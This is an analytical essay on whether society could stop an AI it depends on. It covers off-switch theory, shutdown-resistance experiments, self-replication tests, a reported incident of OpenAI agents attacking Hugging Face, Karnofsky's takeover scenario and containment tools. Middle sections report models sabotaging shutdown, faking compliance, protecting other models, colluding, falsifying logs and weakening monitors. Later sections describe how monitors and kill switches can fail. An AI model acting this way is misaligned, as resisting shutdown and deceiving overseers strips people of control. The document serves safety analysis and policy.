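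The food supply did not depend on GPT-4o, and a newer model was available immediately. OpenAI still brought GPT-4o back because customers were attached to it, much as the essay *Un-unpluggability* had predicted. But OpenAI had withdrawn the model to simplify its product, so it had little reason to resist the protests. It might have ignored them if it had believed the model was dangerous. The protests also only delayed the withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

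### The order to remove Claude from the US government

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk to national security. In a memorandum of 5 March, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

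Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended it on a shared platform that same day, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Much of the work was easy to do without or to give to another model. FedScoop listed uses such as analytical reports, data charts, document summaries and a trial of Claude for coding. But on 2 March the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it would ideally have done before it needed to stop using Claude.

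The Pentagon needed longer because Claude was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Replacing it could take several months or more. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) noted that Hegseth didn't explain why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for another six months.

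At first sight, this is what the fourth premise predicts. A single order covered one company's models, but the agencies that relied on them most got the most time to comply. Officials said the danger was too serious for the usual procedures but left the AI in the most sensitive places for six months.

But officials may not have believed Claude was dangerous. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that a few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, a senior Pentagon official was still telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. If they didn't think Claude was dangerous, the six months show how long they expected a replacement to take,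 but not whether they would leave an AI they truly feared in place for that long.

A court injunction on 26 March suspended the order after 27 days, but left the Pentagon free to move lawfully to other suppliers. Lin's final ruling came on 27 August, five days before the removal deadline. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

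The brief ban still disrupted private companies. Trade associations told Lin's court that it had led to cancelled contracts and thrown work into disarray, and that some contractors would have to redesign what they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners had a fallback and moved its contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Other contractors had already built Claude's work into their products and had no clear guidance on what to do about it.

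### Stops that went ahead

Most decisions to stop an AI model attract little attention. Developers regularly retire old models to free chips for new ones, and Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice. Customers test the replacement, fix what breaks and move over. Businesses can therefore give up a particular model when they have time and a successor is ready. This is less reassuring if the model is unaligned, because the natural successor comes from the same developer and may have the same fault.

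Governments have halted major industries in emergencies. On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Ben Sliney, the manager who gave the order, was on his first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed within roughly two and a half hours, and commercial flights didn't resume until 13 September. Later that month, Congress approved $15 billion in aid and loan guarantees for the airlines.

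Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which supplied nearly 30% of its electricity. By May 2012 all of them were offline. Utilities ran more gas, oil and coal plants, and people and businesses used less electricity. The extra imported fuel cost more than $30 billion a year at its peak. Japan managed without nuclear power for most of the next three years.

The lockdowns of 2020 were more expensive still. Britain's output in April was about a quarter lower than in February. Governments kept food shops, power stations and hospitals open, and many paid the wages of people who couldn't work. Governments also hesitated to lock down at first. Britain's public inquiry later cited a modelling estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

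| What stopped | How long it took | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | Immediate, then reversed within days | GPT-5 |
| Claude in civilian agencies, 2026 | Hours to about a week in many agencies | Other models, or staff |
| Claude in the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months allowed | Other models, after much work |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About five hours | Anthropic's other models, or rivals' |
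| US civilian flights, 2001 | About two and a half hours | Cars and trains, or waiting |
| Japan's reactors, 2011–12 | Almost 14 months | Gas, oil and coal, and lower use |
| Much of normal life, 2020 | Days, after weeks of hesitation | Remote work, with essential work exempt |

These cases show that governments will sometimes accept a very costly stop. Visible danger explains which decisions went ahead better than cost does, since OpenAI reversed one of the cheapest, while governments persisted with lockdowns that cost trillions of dollars. By the time officials grounded aircraft, closed reactors or told people to stay at home, they had seen crashed planes, a nuclear accident or hospitals full of dying patients. An unaligned AI that was waiting to act would give them no comparable evidence, and the auditor's strange code would seem trivial compared with the damage from a shutdown.

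The other difference is that essential services could continue, because Japan had fossil-fuel power stations and the lockdowns exempted the work that kept people alive. No government in these cases stopped something that its food, power or payments depended on without having a substitute. The historical record therefore best supports the expectation that a government would stop one model early, while fallbacks still exist. It offers much less guidance on whether a government would stop an AI that had become essential and had not yet done visible harm.

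Most of Japan's 54 reactors shut down for routine inspections, which Japanese law required about every 13 months, and stayed shut because regulators and local politicians wouldn't approve a restart. Officials could keep a reactor off by failing to decide, without ordering it to close. In the invented case, the AI keeps releasing payments until somebody signs a shutdown order, so indecision keeps it running. If its licence expired every year unless a regulator renewed it, those who wanted to keep the AI running would have to get a decision, though the regulator would still face pressure from the banks and hauliers at each renewal.

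## Whether the AI itself could resist or outlast a shutdown

A government that delays a shutdown for a year gives hauliers time to rehire their dispatchers, but the argument's fifth premise is that the AI will use that year to put itself out of reach. To do that, it would need a reason to avoid a shutdown and a way to keep running on machines that people can't find or won't switch off.

### Why an AI might avoid a shutdown

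Whatever goal an AI has, it can usually do less towards that goal after being switched off, so it can have a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same is true of dispatching freight or proving theorems.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal version of this argument. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that where shutdown is permanent, most possible goals favour avoiding it, because shutdown rules out every other outcome. Suppose an AI could end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off. If its goal ranked the ten at random, being off would come first one time in ten.

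But training makes some goals more likely than others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection to a related theorem, which assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. An AI may also have several goals, including respect for what people want. The theorems describe what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, but the request itself gives the AI new information. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

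Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how real models will behave. But he is arguing against the claim that AIs would carry on towards human extinction after an emphatic warning, and the fifth premise requires much less. It would hold if an AI quietly made itself harder to replace while officials argued.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies conditions under which an AI has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

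A person who always decides correctly will allow good actions and stop bad ones. Waiting therefore beats the robot's best alternative by

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

Suppose the model in the invented case is considering a change to payment software. It estimates a 70% chance that the change will gain people $10 million and a 30% chance that it will cost them $20 million. On average, acting at once is worth $1 million and waiting is worth $7 million, because the person will block the change if it is harmful.

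Even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting remains the better choice in this example as long as they decide wrongly less than 46% of the time. If the AI is 99% sure that the change is good, the limit falls to about 2%. A very confident AI therefore has a reason to bypass even a fairly reliable supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off-switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

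The result also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person's reasoning is imperfect, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants. But too much uncertainty makes the AI ask permission so often that it is hardly any use, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

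The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot wants what is best for the person, which an unaligned AI may not. The game models an AI that developers might try to build, so it offers little reassurance about one that turns out to be unaligned.

"The Off-Switch Game" shows that an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Integration into the economy weakens that reason, even for a well-meaning AI. The more people would lose from a shutdown, the surer the AI will be that carrying on is better for them. An AI that distributes a country's food might ignore a minister's shutdown order, much as a self-driving car might ignore a toddler who pressed its off switch.

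### Tests of whether models resist

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. It gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

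Palisade had not instructed those models to allow the shutdown. When it did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues note that moving the instruction to another part of the prompt also changed how often models sabotaged the shutdown.

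Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. The models had been told to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so, but not which instruction took priority. The DeepMind team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its reasoning was about finishing the task. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when the prompt added that its machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. The same instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

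Palisade's researchers largely agreed that the models were trying to finish a task, not to survive. This is reassuring when someone can write a clear instruction in advance, but less so when an AI does essential work. Gemini complied fully when the shutdown came after it had finished its task, but an AI that releases payments never finishes. Critics of DeepMind's reply added that a model may recognise that staying on would help it, and allow the shutdown only because an explicit instruction outweighs that benefit. Developers can write such an instruction about shutdown, but they can't foresee every other way an AI might protect its work.

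Later tests have not settled the matter. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected each other. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had previously dealt with on friendly terms. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, which business customers' prompts rarely do. But Dawn Song, whose team ran the new experiments, said the team's prompts contained no such language.

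Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test, published in November 2026. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining or hand its work to a replacement. The agent can act through simulated tools. The team tested 15 models from six developers in 6,944 runs. They counted it as self-preservation whenever an agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome its user needed.

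Agents did this in 26.4% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the outcome never happened. The agents usually didn't refuse openly. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Someone who read only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

Several of the results bear directly on an AI that people depend on:

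- When the user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs. If the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, it resisted in 54%.
- Agents resisted most, in 69% of runs, when the decision was to give up access or computing power. Containment may therefore meet as much resistance as a shutdown.
- When the agent itself had to carry out the step, 24% of runs ended with the agent resisting and the step not happening. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, fewer than 18% did. An AI licence that expires by default would have the same advantage.

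The clinic result suggests that even an AI with good intentions might become harder to stop as more people rely on it. But 26% is not an estimate of how often agents resist in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed many of the scenarios to encourage resistance and the simulated person never pushed back. They also counted handing the decision back to the user as delay, though doing so might often be sensible. This made up 43% of the cases for Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents also protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves, so part of what looks like self-preservation may be reluctance to remove something useful.

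### Whether models can copy themselves

Even if an AI resisted shutdown on its developer's servers, it would need copies elsewhere to outlast a determined effort to stop it. *RepliBench* is a set of 86 tasks that cover the abilities this would take, including getting resources, obtaining model weights and keeping copies running for long periods. The first five models tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves this way. They could rent cloud machines and complete many of the other tasks, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted.

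UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in the third quarter of 2025 that several of these abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. As UK AISI points out, the tasks also test each ability separately, so a model might pass every task and still fail to combine the abilities without help.

In May 2026 Palisade published a test of the full process. According to Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.6 took over a remote computer, started a working AI model on it and passed the task to that model in 81% of attempts. A year earlier, Anthropic's previous flagship model had succeeded in about 6%.

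The difference between a 6% and an 81% success rate is larger than it looks, because copies can make more copies. If every copy gets the same number of attempts before somebody removes it, the population grows only if each copy succeeds more than once on average. That takes 17 attempts per copy at a 6% success rate, but two at 81%. The true success rate would be lower, because real machines would be better defended than test machines and their owners would be looking for intruders. Claude's weights aren't public, so the model it copied was almost certainly not itself. Unlike an open-weight model, a company's best model would first have to get its own weights out of the company.

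### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests. Many of the agents tried to cheat instead of solving the problems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

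The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those that Dubach gives from Hugging Face's report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding a system that the agents had overloaded, which erases their messages; they start a new board the same day |
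| 9 July | The first recorded action of the attack takes place |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days and involved 17,613 recorded actions. OpenAI's alert came ten days after the first action and six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs, including that the team that saw the agents'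 messages in May had not made their significance clear to those who handled the July outage.

Stopping the agents was much easier than noticing them. OpenAI ended the test runs and quarantined the research model's weights. It did not mention any attempt by the agents to prevent this, or any copy of the model running elsewhere. The agents were still using OpenAI's chips, so the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. But on the day of the alert they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and it isn't clear how much harder they would have been to stop after another month.

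The agents acted mainly to get a better test score, rather than to survive. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts in the METR and Redwood investigation contained deliberately false outputs. Greenblatt reports that these attempts were easy to notice, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An AI trying to deceive people could use the same methods.

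The incident is also evidence about whether copies would report a plot. OpenAI describes some agents that refused to join because the attack was unethical, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data. It mentions none that alerted a human. The plan didn't need every agent's support, as long as the dissenters didn't alert a human.

Some experts thought the alarm was overdone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors hear that the models are powerful. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when run with the instructions and software its customers use. It also estimated, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted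 staff more than a day before the break-in.

These points make a repeat in a commercial product less likely, but they don't show that the incident was a one-off. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their own systems on other companies, according to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026).

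### Karnofsky's route to safety from shutdown

In an appendix to his 2022 essay, Karnofsky describes how AIs might reach a place where people couldn't shut them down. He again assumes that the AIs cooperate against people, and he calls the details speculative.

In one scenario, people spread AIs through the economy because it is profitable. Apart from scattered incidents, the AIs behave well, and their numbers and influence grow. But most of them run in a few large data centres, which people could attack or switch off if they realised what was happening. So the AIs need a headquarters, meaning property and servers they control. They might persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting these in their own names, or stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. From the headquarters they could earn money, buy more chips, recruit more people and develop weapons, until governments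 became as reluctant to attack them as to attack many small countries.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People spread AIs through the economy | Supported, though companies can often still switch models |
| The AIs behave well until they have a chance to escape | Conjecture. Agents hide things from users in short tests, which is far from waiting for years |
| They use servers without their owners' knowledge | Partly supported by Palisade's copying test and by the days OpenAI's agents went unnoticed |
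| They get people to hold property for them | Conjecture, though it needs no new technology |
| The headquarters grows until governments hesitate to attack it | Conjecture |
| AIs elsewhere join in and they defeat humanity | Conjecture. OpenAI's agents worked together, but nearly all were copies of one model |

The evidence that the second step is important is the weakest. OpenAI's agents were reckless and noisy, and they overloaded a system, which people then had to repair. If unaligned AIs generally behave like that, people will get many warnings while the AIs are still easy to stop. Those warnings would be less useful if developers trained away only the behaviour they could see.

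An AI whose only goal was to keep running wouldn't need to complete Karnofsky's plan. A few rented servers and someone to pay the bills might be enough. People could then shut down every copy they knew about and switch hauliers to a different model without stopping the AI.

Karnofsky adds that keeping human-level AI scarce might be no safer, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of that situation as dry tinder waiting for sparks. If people ran such AI on only a tiny share of the world's chips, an escaped copy would have plenty of other computing power to rent or steal, and few rival AIs competing for it.

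Chips were in short supply in 2026, so an escaped AI would have had to outbid paying customers or take machines whose owners were using them. It would also have started small. By the earlier estimates of copies per chip, 1,000 rented chips would run roughly 1,000 to 5,000 copies of a top model, about as many as a large company has staff. Karnofsky's scenario leaves out another advantage of scarcity. If the economy doesn't depend on the AI, people can search for it and shut down suspect machines without risking food deliveries.

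### What an AI needs from people

An escaped AI would still need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which people provide. Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that stories of AI takeover are wrong on this point. Intelligence is useful for taking over the world, but so are workers, infrastructure and natural resources, which a rogue AI would not have at the start.

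In answer to Karnofsky, Lee imagines an AI trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most of the developed world it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If it chose a remote Pacific island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of guns but not the heavy equipment needed for a world war.

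A human-level AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs is a good objection to the idea that it could win a quick military victory, but a much weaker objection to the idea that it could keep running. A copy hidden in a rented data centre gets electricity and repairs along with every other customer, from people who don't know it is there and who keep it running just by doing their jobs, without any loyalty to it.

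Lee's readers also pointed out that people can work for an AI without meaning to. An AI could earn money from remote work and use it to pay people in distant cities, or read somebody's email and blackmail them. Workers in an Amazon warehouse already pick and pack what software tells them to, so they might not notice if a different AI took over the instructions. Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree less about the danger of integration than about whether people can avoid it. Competition among hauliers suggests that avoiding it won't be easy.

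People and the AI would depend on each other, so each would have some power over the other. The AI has a reason to keep the power stations running, but people could outlast it. They can rehire dispatchers and repair old software within months or years, while an AI without capable robots can't mend power lines, however long it waits. Its best chance of staying on might be to remain so useful that nobody starts rebuilding the alternatives.

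Robots could end the AI's dependence on people. Lee wrote that few if any robots were agile enough to repair overhead power lines, drive delivery lorries or replace failing servers, but one of his readers expected that to change soon. The reader suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another reader preferred to let one person control up to ten repair robots on site, but not over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors could judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they could detect a hidden wireless connection. A ban would be very expensive, as its proposer admitted, and any country that broke it would gain an advantage.

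Robots would also make people more dependent on AI. As long as people drive the haulage firm's 300 lorries, the firm can stop its AI and hand the drivers a printed list of deliveries. If the same AI also drives the lorries, rehiring the dispatchers won't be enough to get the food to the shops.

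## Ways to contain or stop a running AI, and how to keep them usable

As long as people drive the lorries and maintain the data centres, they have ways to stop an AI that turns out to be unaligned. Colgan and colleagues describe six steps, from watching what the AI does to cutting its electricity. They put cutting the electricity last because it is the costliest and least precise step.

### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

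The table follows their account of who acts and why each step may fail, and adds rough estimates of speed and side effects.

| Step | Who acts | How fast | What else stops | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer, or the firm using the AI | Minutes to hours | Nothing | The AI hides what it does, or nobody watches closely |
| Cutting credentials and network access | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes | Work that needs that access | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
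| Stopping the model | The developer | Minutes to hours | Everything the model does for customers | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Closing the facility | The data centre's operator | Minutes if willing, days or more if a court must order it | Every other customer in the building | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
| Forced disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and data centre operators | Probably days | Every online service at the site | One missed connection is enough, and the law is untested |
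| Cutting grid electricity | The utility, the grid operator or a government | Minutes to switch off, far longer to get a lawful order | Possibly neighbours on the same line | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses machines abroad |

Nobody will take the later steps until somebody notices something is wrong. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario about a licensed cyber model, the agent spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving false logs to the firm that runs it, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that real agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, and that one of them then denied it. Staff can also raise the alarm. In the scenario of *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, the public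 learns about an escaped AI from worried employees.

Cutting credentials means cancelling the passwords and digital keys that let an AI into other systems. The company in the invented case would probably start by cutting the model's permission to change software. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a tool for this called Agent Kill Switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the tool manages, but the tool can hardly block an account that nobody knows the agent has.

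Stopping the model is quick only on the developer's own servers. If the operator of another data centre won't stop it voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. When a person misuses an AI, or an ordinary system breaks down, a court can order the owner to act. But if an AI is outside anyone's control, its owner may be willing to obey and still be unable to stop it. The court would then have to order the data centre to act, even though it may have done nothing wrong.

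In an obvious emergency, officials might quickly disregard these legal obstacles. Delay matters more in the case that Colgan and colleagues consider, a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that officials can identify. A judge would have little reason to hurry if the AI had so far only added strange code to payment software.

Officials might instead order other companies to disconnect the site from the internet. A large data centre may connect through many private companies, and the AI can keep using any connection that officials miss. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both.

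Cutting grid power may not stop the computers, because of the backup power that Colgan and colleagues describe. After a fire at an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, nearby data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Several days would be plenty of time for an AI to copy itself elsewhere, if it had access to its weights and a working network connection.

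Some new data centres will barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that an analysis firm tracks 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on their own power. Their announced capacity is about 10.6 gigawatts, roughly what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, though some of it may never be built. Officials might have more influence over these sites through their fuel. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one 2.5-gigawatt campus, which could delay the campus by years. But blocking gas to a finished site might not stop it quickly. An off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours.

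Six steps give much less protection if an AI can make several fail together. If each had a 30% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all six would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. Colgan and colleagues list four ways that people could end up having to cut the power: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control is lost. A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order. If it has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that every step fails is at least 5%, however many steps there are.

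The AI's speed also limits what these steps can do. Colgan and colleagues don't expect a power cut to stop an agent that can move before the order arrives. If an agent needs a day to move, a company that reacts within an hour would catch it, but if officials needed three days to get a court order, the agent could move three times. They also find that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the government give orders to the company that offers an AI, but that company may not control every machine the AI runs on.

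### What companies do now

OpenAI tightened its emergency procedures after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

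This rule removes one of the main reasons for delay. Officials who are unsure whether an AI is dangerous usually leave it running while they investigate, but OpenAI's rule requires stopping it when there is doubt. Software can still do a lot in two half-hours. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, averaged about 180 recorded actions an hour. OpenAI therefore wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, and it has written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

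Automatic shutdown is easiest to accept when it stops very little. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model, and its monitor wrongly flags one in every 100,000 each day. Stopping only the flagged copies would make ten customers a day restart a task, but stopping the whole model at every flag would take the service down ten times a day, and the developer would soon turn automatic shutdown off. Automatically stopping a whole model would need much stronger evidence, such as many copies misbehaving in the same way at once.

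OpenAI's 30-minute rule mainly protects its research, where a pause delays the company's own work. OpenAI offers customers a milder check. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, a monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but it may miss problems or flag legitimate work. The monitor reviews the agent's work as it happens, so it may stop the agent only after a harmful action. A bank whose AI releases payments might want the monitor to approve each large transfer first, although this would slow the payments down.

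OpenAI estimates that its research monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore run about a fifth more copies of its AI on the same chips, which would be a considerable advantage while chips are scarce.

Monitoring can also miss a great deal. Anthropic tested its own system with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each, according to Axios. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them in all ten. These attacks were designed to be hard, so the figures don't show how often the monitor would miss an ordinary fault. But an AI trying to avoid detection could look for the kinds of attack the monitor misses. The research group METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has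 fixed.

Before an AI does anything wrong, companies can also limit what it can reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. The company had its strongest models attack these environments by looking for ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between separate tasks. An offline environment suits a model that is solving practice problems, but a haulage firm couldn't use one because its AI has to exchange messages with warehouses and drivers all day.

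### Chips that need permission to run

Stopping an AI would be easier if nobody had to find it first. Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, told Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024.

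In one possible design, the authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key stored in its hardware. Each licence is valid for one chip and has an expiry time, so nobody can reuse an old licence or transfer it to another chip. When the last valid licence expires, the chip stops calculating. To stop an AI hidden on rented servers, the authority would only have to stop renewing the licences for those servers. If it didn't know which servers they were, it could refuse to renew any chip's licence until the owner had shown what the chip was running.

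This would need several things that don't exist yet. The think tank says versions of the technology are already in use but need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Someone would also have to protect the secret key, because an AI that stole it could renew its own licences.

Another gap is that chips already sold lack the mechanism. Suppose annual sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold each year, and every chip sold from January 2027 has the mechanism. After three years, chips without it would provide only about 6% of the world's AI computing power. But that 6% would be all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2026, apart from chips that had worn out, and it could run tens of millions of copies of a top 2026 model.

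If each chip's licence lasted one minute, officials could stop an AI almost at once, but a two-minute fault in the licensing system would stop the AI in every hospital and bank. A 30-day licence would survive the fault, but an AI could run for up to 30 days after officials decided to stop it. The best length therefore depends on what the chip is used for. A chip that serves a payment system might need a longer licence than one used for research.

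Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece about the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that a built-in switch is a security risk. Anyone who broke into the switch could turn off services that people rely on. This objection is stronger against a single switch for every chip than against a company's control over its own model, and it grows stronger as people depend more on AI. Separate authorities for different countries or industries would limit the damage from one break-in. But if all of them had to approve a licence, a fault in any one would stop the chips. If any one of them could approve it, the AI would have to steal only one key.

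### Open weights and the chips they run on

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because it cannot trace the people who have copies or repair the copies they hold. It can remove the file from the website where people download it, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. Some will have altered the model or put it in a product under another name, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's model in Composer 2. Even if every honest user deleted the file, one person who kept it could distribute it again.

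Chips are easier to control than files. A paper by researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI, called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. Officials can find large collections of chips, keep particular people from getting them and count them, but they can't do this with a file that fits on a hard drive. A few companies also make almost all of the chips.

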